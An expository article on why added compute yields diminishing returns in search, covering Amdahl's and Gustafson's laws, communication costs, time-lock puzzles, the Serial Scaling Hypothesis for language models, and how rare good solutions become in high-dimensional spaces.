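# Limits to Speedup and Returns on Added Compute in High-Dimensional Search

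## Two ways in which added compute can fail to pay

In computing, a search is any procedure that looks through a set of candidates for one good enough to use. Examples include breaking a code, finding a molecule's lowest-energy shape, and choosing the settings of a neural network. Two things limit how much a search gains from more computing power. Some steps must wait for the results of others, and extra machines don't shorten that wait. Good candidates may also be so rare that each additional period of searching adds less than the one before. Companies that build AI systems face both limits because they use more and more computing power to train their systems and to let them work longer on each question.

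### The parts of a search

Compute is the amount of calculation used for a task. Engineers measure it in arithmetic operations, machine-hours or, for language models, tokens, which are the word fragments a model reads and writes. A large computer has many thousands of processors, the hardware units that carry out instructions. Compute differs from elapsed time because processors can run at once. A program that runs for one hour on eight processors uses eight hours of processor time, according to the beginners' tutorial from Livermore Computing, the supercomputing centre of a US national laboratory. Speedup is the time a task takes on one processor divided by the time it takes on many.

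The search space is the set of all candidates, and its dimension is the number of values needed to specify one. For example, a 40-bit key is a secret string of 40 zeros and ones, so its search space has dimension 40 and contains 2⁴⁰ keys, about 1.1 trillion. The objective is the property the searcher wants in a candidate, such as low energy in a molecule or the ability to decrypt a message in a key.

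A verifier judges whether a candidate meets the objective. A candidate key is easy to check by decrypting the message and looking for readable text. For the output of an AI system, the verifier may be a proof checker, a suite of software tests or a score from another model, and such scores can be nearly useless. In one trial in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a language model scored 180 recorded runs of AI agents, drawn from sets in which some attempts had succeeded and others had failed, and 139 of the scores lay between 0.45 and 0.55. With a verifier like that, a search can produce a good answer and still return a bad one. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Wei proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He calls this a law, but he generalises it from the history of machine learning rather than deriving it.

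Blind search draws candidates without using the results of earlier draws. In adaptive search, the searcher uses earlier results to choose what to try next. *Rounds in a combinatorial search problem* (2016) defines the cases in between by their number of rounds. In each round, the searcher asks a batch of questions all at once and reads the answers before choosing the next batch.

Waiting for answers before choosing the next question reduces the number of questions a search needs. Suppose an object lies in one of 1,024 places along a line, and the searcher may ask only whether it lies to the left of a given point. A searcher who asks one question at a time can halve the range with every answer and needs ten questions. A searcher who must ask everything in advance needs 1,023, one for each boundary between neighbouring places. Two rounds take 62 questions, with 31 to divide the line into 32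 stretches and 31 more to find the place within the right stretch.

How much a searcher loses by preparing all its questions in advance depends on which questions it may ask. *The power of adaptivity in source identification with time queries* (2020) contrasts search on a line with the game of Twenty Questions, where a question may concern any subset of the places. In that game, ten questions prepared in advance are enough to search up to 1,024 places. The searcher numbers the places in binary and asks about each digit, and knowing the earlier answers would not improve the later questions.

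### Finishing sooner and finding better

More compute might make a search finish sooner, if more processors share the same work, or improve its result, if the total amount of search grows. Supercomputer engineers make a closely related distinction between strong scaling, where the problem stays the same size and the aim is to finish it faster, and weak scaling, where the problem grows with the machine and the aim is to finish a larger one in the same time. Writing about AI often conflates faster searches with better results, partly because many charts show compute alone on the horizontal axis, so a reader cannot tell whether one machine ran for a long time or many ran at once.

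The two questions have opposite answers for key search. In January 1997, RSA Data Security offered prizes for breaking a series of ciphers, the weakest of which had a 40-bit key. Goldberg (1997) announced in *Last nail for US crypto export policy?* that he had found that key in just under three and a half hours, using about 250 idle workstations at Berkeley that together tried 100 billion keys an hour. Trying every key at that rate would take eleven hours, so he found the right one about a third of the way through.

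Those machines worked independently. *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (Rivest, Shamir and Wagner, 1996) calls key search "trivially parallelizable", meaning that N computers make it run N times faster. No search could gain more speed from N computers. Five hundred workstations would have covered the space in five and a half hours, and a thousand in under three.

Adding machines helps much less when the goal is to search a larger space. Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys, so twice as many machines can search keys only one bit longer in the same time. To cover a 56-bit space in eleven hours, Goldberg would have needed 65,536 times as many workstations, or more than 16 million. The volunteers of distributed.net, a network that pools spare time on home and office computers, found a 56-bit key in 1997 after 250 days. A 64-bit key took them nearly five years. They began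 on a 72-bit key in December 2002 and had tried less than 16% of the possibilities by March 2026, although computers had become much faster.

In a treasure hunt where each clue gives the location of the next, a second hunter cannot speed up the search. Rivest and his co-authors designed a mathematical version that lets a sender lock a message for a chosen length of time. The solver squares a starting number, divides by a large fixed number n and keeps the remainder. The solver then does the same with each new remainder, for t squarings in total. The last remainder unlocks the message. Each squaring needs the previous result, so the solver cannot run the second half on another machine at the same time as the first.

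In 1999 Rivest published a puzzle of this kind that required roughly 80 trillion squarings, and he expected it to last 35 years. Bernard Fabrot solved it in April 2019 on a single home-computer processor. The calculation took three and a half years according to MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*, or three years and three months according to Rivest's *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (2019). A second team finished a few weeks later after two months of computation, using a new squaring method on a chip it had configured for the purpose. The team did the squarings about twenty times as fast as Fabrot, without dividing them among machines.

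A second machine speeds up the search for the key but does not help in following the trail. Returns diminish only for the key, because a machine that works twice as long gets twice as far along the trail but can find a key only one bit longer.

Rivest and colleagues wrote that repeated squaring "seems" to be intrinsically sequential and that they knew of no obvious way to parallelize it to any large degree, but they did not prove that no such way exists. The maker of a puzzle does have a shortcut, because the maker knows the two prime numbers whose product is n. For example, suppose n is 77 and the starting number is 2. Squaring repeatedly and keeping the remainder on division by 77 gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so ten squarings lead to 16. (The remainders repeat this soon because n is small.) Ten squarings amount to raising 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Someone who knows that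 77 is 7 × 11 can multiply 6 by 10 to get 60, find that 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 on division by 60, and compute 2⁴ = 16 without doing the ten squarings.

A chain of steps may therefore come from the method rather than the problem. Livermore Computing makes the same point with the Fibonacci numbers. A formula gives any number in the series directly, even though each is the sum of the two before it and so seems to require calculating them in order.

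Language models can use compute in either way. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* distinguishes sequential use, in which a model reasons, revises or acts one step after another, from parallel use, in which a model writes many candidate answers and a verifier or another rule chooses among them. Parallel use resembles key search and can run into the same limit, though a trained model's guesses are much better than random ones. Once the easy problems are solved, each additional one often requires exponentially more compute, according to *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026), which therefore favours using more compute on each answer. Doing so replaces one limit with the other, because longer work on a single answer is harder to divide among machines.

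### Three shapes of return

Three curves are common in plots of results against compute. The first levels off at a ceiling. The second, a logarithmic curve, keeps rising but gains only a fixed amount each time compute grows by a given factor. The third is a power law, in which the result is proportional to compute raised to a fixed power. The table gives an example of each.

| Compute, as a multiple of the start | Bounded: speedup when 5% of the work cannot be shared | Logarithmic: longest key searchable in a fixed time | Power law: a language model's error, with exponent −0.05 |
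|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 40.0 bits | 6.00 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 43.3 bits | 5.35 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 46.6 bits | 4.77 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 50.0 bits | 4.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 20.0 | 59.9 bits | 3.01 |

The bounded column follows Amdahl's law, the standard formula for the speedup of a task when part of it cannot be parallelized. On ordinary axes, the curve rises steeply and then levels off just under 20. On a logarithmic horizontal axis, where equal steps to the right multiply compute by the same factor, the curve is S-shaped.

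In the key-length column, each tenfold increase in machines adds 3.3 bits, whatever the starting point. On ordinary axes the curve never stops rising, but it soon looks almost level. On a logarithmic horizontal axis it is a straight line, which looks like steady progress. The philosopher Toby Ord objects to such charts in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025). When OpenAI introduced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, it plotted accuracy on competition mathematics against compute on such an axis, and the points rose in a neat line. The line means that each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the compute by the same factor.

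A power law plots as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and the slope of the line equals the exponent. A slope of one means that the two quantities are proportional. When Ord plots the cost of AI agents against time on such axes, for example, every constant hourly cost is a line of slope one. Slopes far below one mean poor returns, but they are hard to judge by eye because whoever draws the chart can stretch either axis. Ord's *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025) examines a well-known example, the charts OpenAI published in 2020 of how a language model's test loss (a measure of its error in predicting text) falls as compute grows. The lines run from one corner to the other, but the exponent is only about −0.05, so halving the loss from 6 to 3 took a million times the compute.

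These shapes are hard to tell apart over a short range. The middle of an S-curve looks straight on a logarithmic horizontal axis, and on many benchmarks that middle covers most of the climb, from about 20% of problems solved to about 80%. A weak power law also looks nearly straight on that axis over a short range. In the table, the loss falls by 0.65, 0.58 and 0.52 over the first three tenfold increases, and a little measurement noise would hide the bend. Anyone who extends such a line by another factor of a thousand is assuming a shape that the data may not establish.

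The curves also don't measure what a result is worth. Forethought's essay allows that profits might rise quickly with quality even while quality rises slowly with compute. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *thoughts on toby ords ai scaling series*, suggests there may be thresholds, so that a single $100,000 query might solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not. The reply leaves open whether such thresholds exist.

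### Kinds of evidence

Claims about returns on compute rest on theorems, controlled experiments, records of working systems, economic estimates and expert judgement. A theorem is certain wherever its assumptions hold, but it is hard to know whether a real search satisfies them. A single assumption can change the conclusion. In the search for an object on a line, the advantage of adapting each question to earlier answers disappears entirely if the searcher can ask about any subset of places.

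An experiment that varies only compute can show that added compute caused a gain, but not that the gain will continue at larger scales or on other tasks. AI companies often publish charts without such controls. In late 2024, OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1. At its most expensive setting, o3 scored 88% on a set of abstract puzzles on which o1 had reached 32%. But that setting used more than a thousand times the compute of o1's cheapest setting, no test compared the two models at equal cost, and OpenAI had tuned o3 for the puzzles. For these reasons, Forethought's essay calls the published data weak evidence of improvement.

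Records of working systems include the overheads and accidents that experimenters try to remove, which makes them realistic but hard to interpret. In the 1997 contest, a group coordinated from Zurich used about 1,200 machines, nearly five times as many as Goldberg had, to find the same 40-bit key. It took a few minutes longer than he did, according to Clayton, who kept an account of the contest at Cambridge. The extra machines may still have helped, since the Zurich machines may have been slower or the group may have tried the keys in an unluckier order.

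Economic estimates extrapolate measured rates to conditions nobody has observed. In January 2025, Ord estimated that the compute cost of a given AI result was falling about fourfold a year, so a thousandfold fall would take five years. It would take more than six years at threefold a year, and only three at tenfold. Experts can judge questions for which no data exist yet, but they may be right about one part of a question and badly wrong about another. Rivest correctly predicted that solvers would have to perform his 80 trillion squarings one after another, but he misjudged how long that would take because, as he told MIT CSAIL, the resources needed for each squaring had fallen much further than he predicted.

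## Theory: steps that must wait for one another

### A fixed task and a growing task

In the 1960s many computer designers expected the next large gains in speed to come from connecting several computers. Amdahl (1967) disagreed. About 40% of the instructions that programs executed were data management housekeeping, and this work appeared to be sequential. A machine built for a single purpose might halve that share, but he thought it highly improbable that any machine could cut it to a third. He concluded that the housekeeping alone would limit parallel machines to five to seven times the speed of a sequential one.

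His article contains no equations, but the formula that now bears his name follows from the same reasoning. Suppose a task takes one unit of time on one processor. Its serial fraction, s, is the share of that time that processors cannot divide among themselves. If N processors share the rest perfectly, they finish it in (1 − s)/N. The whole task then takes s + (1 − s)/N, and dividing the original time by the new one gives Amdahl's law:

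speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

With a serial fraction of 5%, 64 processors take 0.05 + 0.0148 of the time one processor takes, a speedup of 15.4. Doubling to 128 processors raises the speedup only to 17.4. No number of processors can raise it above 1/0.05, or 20, and 19 processors are enough to reach half that limit.

Two decades later, *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 for three physical simulations on a 1,024-processor machine at Sandia National Laboratories. Gustafson put the simulations' serial fractions at 0.4% to 0.8%, for which Amdahl's law allows speedups of only about 110 to 200. Newspaper articles suggested that Sandia had disproved the law, according to the NASA report *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988).

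Sandia had in fact measured something else. Gustafson observed that people who get a larger machine rarely run the old problem on it. They choose a finer grid or a more detailed model and let the program run for as long as before. He therefore started from the parallel run. Suppose that run takes one unit of time, of which a share s is serial. A single processor would need s for the serial part and N times as long for the rest, so

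scaled speedup = s + (1 − s)N

With s at 5% and 64 processors, this comes to 60.9.

The two formulas agree once s has the same meaning in both. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* points out that Gustafson defined s as a share of the running time on N processors, whereas Amdahl's law uses the time on one. In the example, the enlarged task would take 60.85 units on one processor. Its serial part is still 0.05 units, so the serial share falls to 0.08%. Putting 0.08% into Amdahl's law gives the same speedup of 60.9.

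Amdahl's law describes strong scaling, where the task stays fixed, and Gustafson's describes weak scaling, where the task grows with the machine. Gustafson's formula assumes that the serial part stays constant as the task grows, which he found to be roughly true at Sandia but is not always true. He lists the number of timesteps among the things that users increase, but each timestep in a simulation normally starts from the result of the one before, so adding timesteps lengthens the serial part. The formula also measures work, which can grow faster than progress. If the work grows as the cube of a problem's size, twice as many processors can handle a problem only 26% larger in the same time.

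### The cost of communication

Both formulas leave out the time that processors spend exchanging data. Suppose each processor adds a fixed amount c to the running time, because every processor must exchange results with every other in turn. The time for a fixed task becomes s + (1 − s)/N + cN. Adding processors shrinks the middle term and enlarges the last one. The total is smallest when those two terms are equal, at N = √((1 − s)/c).

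If the serial fraction is 5% and c is 0.0001, speedup peaks at 14.4 with about 97 processors. Adding more processors slows the task down. The table compares this case with the other two.

| Processors | Fixed task, no communication cost | Fixed task, communication cost of 0.0001 per processor | Task that grows with the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 7.7 |
| 64 | 15.4 | 14.0 | 60.9 |
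| 97 | 16.7 | 14.4 | 92.2 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 6.6 | 950 |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 0.95 | 9,500 |

At 10,000 processors, the machine takes longer than a single processor would. Engineers call this parallel slowdown. In *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, Gunther (2008) modeled processors queueing for a shared connection and derived almost the same formula, with its peak in the same place. He compared the communication term to Brooks's law in software engineering, which holds that adding people to a late project makes it later.

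The number of processors at which speedup peaks depends on how they communicate. If they combine their results in pairs, then in pairs of pairs, and so on, communication time grows with the logarithm of N instead of with N itself. With the same constant c for each level of pairing, the best number of processors rises from 97 to about 6,600, and the speedup exceeds 19. A better pattern of communication can remove most of the slowdown, but Amdahl's limit of 20 still applies.

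### Work and critical path

Amdahl's law treats a task as having one part that can't be divided and another that can be divided perfectly. Real tasks have many steps, and some need the results of others. The work of a task is its total number of steps. Its critical path, or depth, is the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before.

Adding up 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions by any method, so the work is 1,023. Someone who keeps a running total must do the additions one after another, so the critical path is also 1,023. Adding the numbers in pairs, then the sums in pairs, and so on, takes the same number of additions but has a critical path of only ten.

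The steps on the critical path cannot overlap, so no number of processors can finish in less time than that path takes. N processors also cannot finish in less time than the work divided by N. If no processor is idle while a step is ready, the time is at most the sum of these two figures. For 64 processors adding in pairs, the lower bound is 16 steps, the upper bound is 26, and the actual time is 21. With 512 processors, the addition takes ten steps, a speedup of 102, and any further processors would be idle.

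The maximum speedup is therefore the total work divided by the length of the critical path. Amdahl's ceiling of 20 is this ratio for a task whose critical path is a twentieth of its work. The critical path of an adaptive search has at least one step for each round.

Once the critical path limits the running time, reducing it further requires either a method with a shorter path or faster steps. Adding numbers in pairs shortens the path, while the second team to solve Rivest's puzzle made each step faster.

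### Racing independent runs

Many search programs make random choices, so the same problem may take minutes on one run and hours on the next. An easy way to use many processors is to run copies that don't communicate, one on each processor, and stop them all when one succeeds. Truchet, Richoux and Codognet (2012), in *Prediction of Parallel Speed-ups for Las Vegas Algorithms*, worked out when N copies will be N times as fast as one.

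Suppose every run needs a minimum time t₀, perhaps to load data or to reach a promising region, followed by a random wait with an average of m. Suppose also that the wait is exponential, meaning that the chance of success in the next minute is the same however long the run has already waited. The probability that one run is still waiting after a further time t is then e^(−t/m). The probability that all N runs are still waiting is that number multiplied by itself N times, or e^(−Nt/m), which describes an exponential wait with an average of m/N. Racing divides the wait by N but does nothing to the minimum time, so

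speedup = (t₀ + m) / (t₀ + m/N)

This can approach 1 + m/t₀ but never exceed it.

If the minimum is one hour and the average wait after that is 99 hours, a single run takes 100 hours on average. The average time falls to 10.9 hours with ten copies and two hours with 99. With a thousand copies it is about an hour and six minutes, a speedup of 91. The speedup cannot exceed 100, however many copies run. The formula is Amdahl's law with a serial fraction of 1%, which is the minimum's share of the average single run.

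Truchet and colleagues tested the prediction on three puzzles with up to 256 processor cores. In one, the program had to arrange 700 notes so that all the intervals between neighbours differed. Over 720 single runs, it needed 110,393 iterations on average and never fewer than 1,217, which implies a speedup ceiling of about 91. The measured speedup on 256 cores was 48, well below the predicted 67.

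Another puzzle was to find a Costas array, a pattern of marks used in radar and sonar. The average run took 183 million iterations, and the shortest of 638 runs took 321,361. With the minimum set to zero, the predicted speedup equaled the number of cores. The measured speedup on 256 cores was 290, but this was an average of only 50 parallel runs, so the excess over 256 may be chance. In an earlier experiment, speedup was still proportional to the number of cores at 8,192 cores.

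Estimating the minimum run time from the shortest observed run can mislead, because some run will be shortest even if there is no true minimum. For the Costas array, the shortest of 638 purely exponential waits would average about 288,000 iterations, close to the observed shortest run. For the notes puzzle, it would average about 150, and the observed shortest run was eight times that. The data therefore support a real minimum for the notes puzzle, which has a speedup ceiling, and none for the Costas array, which does not have a ceiling.

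A program that is faster on one processor may gain less from racing many copies of itself. Arbelaez, Truchet and Codognet (2013), in *Using Sequential Runtime Distributions for the Parallel Speedup Prediction*, ran two programs for satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. On one formula, CCASAT took 459 seconds on average and Sparrow took 794, but their fastest runs, out of 500 each, took 104 and 98 seconds. If those times are close to the true minimums, Sparrow would catch up with CCASAT given enough copies of each, and neither program could become ten times as fast by racing.

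### Problems that are serial by any method

A long critical path may come from the method rather than the problem, as the running total shows. Complexity theorists study whether some problems have a long path under every practical method. They begin with the class P, the problems that a computer can solve in at most some fixed power of n steps, where n is the size of the input. A problem in P counts as efficiently parallel if it can be solved in at most some fixed power of log n steps, using a number of processors that is at most some fixed power of n. For an input of a million symbols, the base-2 logarithm is about 20 and its square is about 400, so such a method can be very fast.

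Some problems in P are P-complete, which means that any other problem in P can be translated into them with little computation. The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to compute a circuit's output from a diagram of its logic gates and the values of its inputs. The obvious method evaluates each gate after the gates that feed it. Each step is easy, but nobody knows a general way to skip ahead. An efficient parallel method for this problem would, through translation, provide one for every problem in P. Most theorists doubt that such a method exists, though no one has proved that it doesn't.

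Other P-complete problems look quite different. In one, a computer repeatedly updates a row of black and white cells. Under Rule 110, each cell's new colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours, so eight cases define the whole rule. Yet predicting a cell's colour many updates later is P-complete.

### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) apply this theory to AI in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*. They hypothesize that for many important problems in machine learning, including reasoning and decision making, more parallel computation is not enough and progress requires more sequential steps. They object that scaling studies usually report computation as a single number that combines width and depth.

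Their definition uses threshold circuits, which are networks of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. Gates may have any number of inputs. A problem is in the class TC if threshold circuits can solve it with at most some power of n gates and a depth of at most some power of the logarithm of n. Liu and colleagues call problems in TC parallel and all others inherently serial. TC is the same class as the efficiently parallel problems above, but defining it with threshold circuits makes the comparison with AI easier because these circuits resemble neural networks.

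Liu and colleagues propose four kinds of inherently serial problem: predicting patterns such as Rule 110, simulating many interacting bodies, making sequences of decisions and answering mathematical questions. The evidence is uneven. The case for Rule 110 rests on established proofs. For sequences of decisions, they prove a new theorem, but about environments they constructed for the purpose. For mathematics, they argue by analogy that solving a school word problem is like evaluating a circuit of arithmetic gates, since both mean working through a graph of quantities that depend on one another. That makes the general problem serial, but an actual word problem may have only a handful of steps.

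### Depth in language models

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer handles all the tokens at once but needs the output of the layer before it. A model with 96 layers therefore takes 96 sequential steps to produce its next token, whether the question is ten words long or ten thousand. Widening the layers allows more calculation within each step but adds no steps. One pass through the model can therefore solve only problems in TC⁰, the part of TC in which circuit depth does not grow with the input.

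Older recurrent networks, which carry a running memory from token to token, escape this limit, but they must read their input one token at a time. Newer designs such as Mamba also carry a running memory, but they update it in a way that lets the hardware process many tokens at once. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) explains that this parallelism makes them subject to the limit, because such a model cannot take more sequential steps within a pass when an input requires them.

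A model can take more steps by writing out its reasoning. Each token it writes becomes part of the input to the next pass, so in a 96-layer model every token adds another 96 steps to the chain. Liu and colleagues count 3,145,728 sequential steps when such a model writes 32,768 tokens.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that a fixed-depth transformer that writes T intermediate tokens can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve. They then trained small transformers on four tasks, with and without intermediate steps. Modular addition, which is easy to do in parallel, required very few layers. On repeated squaring, circuit evaluation and combining many rearrangements of a set of objects, transformers that answered directly needed many layers or failed. Those that wrote out their steps succeeded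 with a few layers.

A single pass can fail even on a problem that is not inherently serial, such as combining the rearrangements. A computer can combine them in pairs, like the numbers in the sum, so the critical path grows only with the logarithm of the number of rearrangements. A single pass can still fail because the path grows while the number of layers stays fixed.

How much written reasoning helps depends on its length. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that reasoning adds little if the number of tokens is proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. If the number is proportional to the length itself, a transformer can simulate any finite-state machine. If it can be any fixed power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, but Merrill and Sabharwal consider so many passes through a large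 model likely to be intractable in practice. These proofs concern what a transformer could compute with ideal weights, which training may not find.

Some measurements fit this account. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that a Gemini model used about 47 reasoning tokens per step of the shortest plan, at every plan length it solved. Its failures often occurred when its output was near its maximum length. The paper cites the steady ratio as support for the Serial Scaling Hypothesis. The ratio suggests that the model worked through each plan step by step, but not that every other method must do the same.

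Written reasoning can also create waiting that the problem does not require, because the model generates tokens one after another even when they don't depend on each other. *Message Passing Enables Efficient Reasoning* (2026) proposes models that run several threads of reasoning at once and send messages between them. This approach scaled better than a single chain as Sudoku grids and logical formulas grew larger. Splitting the work can waste tokens, however. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), separate attempts at programming problems saved time but scored lower than repeated refinement of one answer with the same number of tokens.

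### Why diffusion adds little depth

Diffusion models, which generate most AI images and some text, start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step. Each step needs the result of the last, so a thousand steps take a thousand passes through the network, one after another. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the problems these models can solve don't require such a long sequence. If one pass of the network stays within TC⁰, then any problem the model can solve with high probability, even with unlimited steps, is also in TC⁰.

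The proof starts from an earlier result that the error from using a limited number of diffusion steps shrinks roughly in proportion to d/T, where T is the number of steps and d is the intrinsic dimension of the output, or the number of independent ways it can vary. If d stays the same as problems grow, some fixed number of steps gives the right answer more than half the time for problems of every size. Each step is a pass of fixed depth, so the total depth is also fixed. Running many copies in parallel and taking a majority vote then removes the remaining errors and adds at most a constant to the depth.

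This seems to hold in practice. Liu and colleagues cite studies in which image quality stopped improving after about 300 steps and a language model predicted text about as well with 32 steps as with 1,024.

The theorem requires that the network be well trained for the standard task of removing noise and that the intrinsic dimension of its output stay fixed. The first condition is needed because a network trained for another task could in principle carry out any computation over its steps. A diffusion model that writes longer reasoning for harder problems may not meet the second condition, so the theorem does not rule out diffusion models that reason in text.

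### What the hypothesis leaves open

The distinction depends on the assumption that TC is smaller than P. If someone proved the two classes equal, no problem in P would be inherently serial, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their formal framework would then be invalid.

Even if the assumption is true, an inherently serial problem may allow a large speedup. Suppose a problem takes n steps on one processor and √n steps with a parallel method. For an input of a million symbols, the parallel method would be a thousand times as fast. If no better method existed, the problem would still count as inherently serial, because √n eventually outgrows every power of log n. The theory describes how the critical path grows with problem size, but it doesn't give the speedup at a particular size.

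The theory also concerns the worst case. A puzzle like Sudoku may be serial in general even if most of the puzzles people solve have many blanks that a solver could fill in independently. Liu and colleagues concede that a parallel method may cover most cases in practice, and they call for experiments that vary the mix of serial and parallel computation on real tasks.

An approximate answer may be good enough and easier to compute in parallel. A simulation of many bodies, for example, can be useful without tracking every particle exactly. But some problems are P-complete even to approximate. One is estimating, within a fixed factor, the depth of the deepest gate that outputs 1 in a circuit of alternating AND and OR gates. Liu and colleagues built their decision environments from this problem. If TC is smaller than P, any parallel rule for choosing actions will earn an arbitrarily small share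 of the best possible reward in some of these environments. Liu and colleagues note that some applications can tolerate such failures if they are rare.

The hypothesis applies mainly to problems in P. For harder problems, Liu and colleagues expect the total amount of computation to matter more than its order, as it does in key search.

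## Theory: how rare good solutions are and what blind search returns

Unlike key search, where only one candidate works, most searches have many acceptable candidates. A blind search takes 1/p draws on average, where p is the solution density, the probability that a candidate drawn at random is good enough. For a single problem with small p, the chance that every draw fails is about 37% after 1/p draws and below 1% after 5/p. Across a set of problems with very different densities, the share still unsolved falls much more slowly, and in some experiments with repeated sampling from language models it follows a power law.

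### How volume shrinks with dimension

Suppose a candidate consists of d values and each must fall in the right tenth of its range. One random draw in ten gets the first value right, one in 100 gets the first two right, and a fraction 10^(−d) gets all d right. A blind search therefore needs a million draws on average in six dimensions and ten million in seven. Ten times the compute lets the search handle one more dimension, however many there were before.

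With looser requirements, the problem appears only at higher dimensions. If each value may fall anywhere in 90% of its range, most random draws succeed in a few dimensions, but only about one in 37,600 succeeds in 100 dimensions. Similarly, a ball that just fits inside a cube fills less of it as the number of dimensions grows. A circle covers 79% of its square, and a three-dimensional ball fills 52% of its cube. The ball fills 0.25% of the cube in ten dimensions and less than one part in 10⁶⁹ in 100 dimensions, where nearly all of the cube's volume lies in the corners outside the ball.

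A trained model that guesses well raises the density of good solutions among the draws. If it gets each value right half the time instead of a tenth of the time, a search over 20 dimensions takes about a million draws instead of 10²⁰. Each further dimension still doubles the number of draws.

Sometimes there is no pass mark, and the searcher wants to get as close as possible to a target. In d dimensions, the region within a distance r of the target has a volume of cr^d, where c depends only on d. If the whole space has a volume of one, about one of N random draws lands in that region when N × cr^d = 1. Solving for r gives the typical distance of the nearest draw:

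r = (cN)^(−1/d)

The distance therefore falls as N^(−1/d), a power law whose exponent approaches zero as the number of dimensions d grows. With 100 dimensions, ten times as many draws multiply the distance by 10^(−1/100), or 0.977, a reduction of about 2%. A million times as many draws reduce it by only 13%.

| Dimensions | Distance left after ten times the draws | Multiple of draws needed to halve the distance |
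|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2 |
| 3 | 46% | 8 |
| 10 | 79% | 1,024 |
| 100 | 97.7% | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

### Effective dimension

These figures assume that every dimension matters. If a program has 100 settings but only three affect the result, and each of those three must fall in the right tenth of its range, one random draw in 1,000 succeeds. The effective dimension is the number of independent directions in which a change makes a noticeable difference, here three. A direction can involve more than one setting. For example, two settings that matter only through their product count as one direction.

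Random draws work better than a grid when the effective dimension is low, meaning that only a few of the settings affect the result much. Suppose an engineer has 64 trials to choose three settings and does not know that only one of them matters. A grid with four values of each setting uses all 64 trials but tests only four values of the setting that matters, while random draws test 64.

The effective dimension also depends on how good the result must be. Suppose one setting has ten times as much influence as a second, which has ten times as much as a third. At a loose standard, the most influential setting must lie in the right tenth of its range and the others may take any value, so one draw in ten succeeds. At a standard ten times as strict, the first setting must lie in the right hundredth of its range and the second in the right tenth, so one draw in 1,000 succeeds. Another tenfold tightening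 also constrains the third setting, and only one draw in a million succeeds. The first tightening multiplies the expected number of draws by 100 and the second by 1,000, because settings that were negligible at the looser standard begin to matter.

The number of weights in a neural network is therefore a poor guide to how hard the network is to improve by random search. Some experimenters have measured the density of good weight settings directly.

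### The best of many draws

A searcher who keeps the best candidate so far needs to know how quality varies among candidates, especially how common exceptional ones are. The typical best of N draws is roughly the value z that one draw in N exceeds, which is the z that solves N × P(quality > z) = 1.

In an exponential distribution with a mean of one, the chance of exceeding z is e^(−z), so the typical best of N samples is ln N, the natural logarithm of N. In a normal distribution, or bell curve, the chance falls roughly as e^(−z²/2), so the typical best is about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. Extreme values are much more common in a Pareto distribution, which has a fat tail. The chance of exceeding z is z^(−β), so the typical best is N^(1/β), a power of N.

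| Distribution of quality | Growth of the typical best | Average best of 1,000 | Average best of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 1 − 1/N | 0.999 | 0.999999 |
| Normal, in standard deviations above the mean | √(2 ln N) | 3.24 | 4.86 |
| Exponential with a mean of 1 | ln N | 7.49 | 14.39 |
| Pareto with β = 2 and a minimum of 1 | √N | 56 | 1,772 |

The averages differ somewhat from the formulas, which are approximations. For the normal distribution, √(2 ln N) gives 3.7 and 5.3.

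Taking a thousand times as many draws raises the best value by half in the normal case, nearly doubles it in the exponential case and multiplies it by more than 30 in the Pareto case. Doubling the normal case's best value of 3.24 would take more than ten billion draws.

New records are equally rare in every row. Jones (2022) proves in *Recipes and Economic Growth* that, for any continuous distribution, the chance that the next draw beats the best of the first K is about 1/K when K is large, apart from random variation. Counting the first draw as a record, a searcher sees an average of 7.5 records in the first 1,000 draws and 14.4 in the first million.

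The rows differ in how far each new record exceeds the old one. For the exponential distribution, the margin averages one unit, however high the old record was. For the normal distribution, the average margin shrinks as the record rises. For the Pareto distribution in the table, a new record is on average twice the old one.

A thousand past results may not show which case applies, because the distributions differ most in their extreme values and a sample of that size contains very few of them.

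### Research as a series of draws

Economists have used the same mathematics to explain why growth doesn't keep accelerating as the number of researchers rises. In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, Kortum (1997) modelled researchers as drawing production techniques at random, with the economy using the best technique found so far for each good. As that technique improves, breakthroughs become harder to find. Kortum wanted to explain why US research employment had risen sixfold in four decades while patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant.

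If techniques follow a Pareto distribution, the growth rate of productivity equals the growth rate of the total number of draws divided by β. With β at 2, productivity grows 2% a year when total draws grow 4% a year. If researchers made the same number of new draws every year, the total would grow by a smaller percentage each year, and productivity growth would fall towards zero.

The result depends on the distribution having a fat tail. As Jones explains, if techniques follow an exponential distribution and the number of draws grows by a steady percentage, productivity rises by a fixed amount each year, which is an ever smaller percentage of the total.

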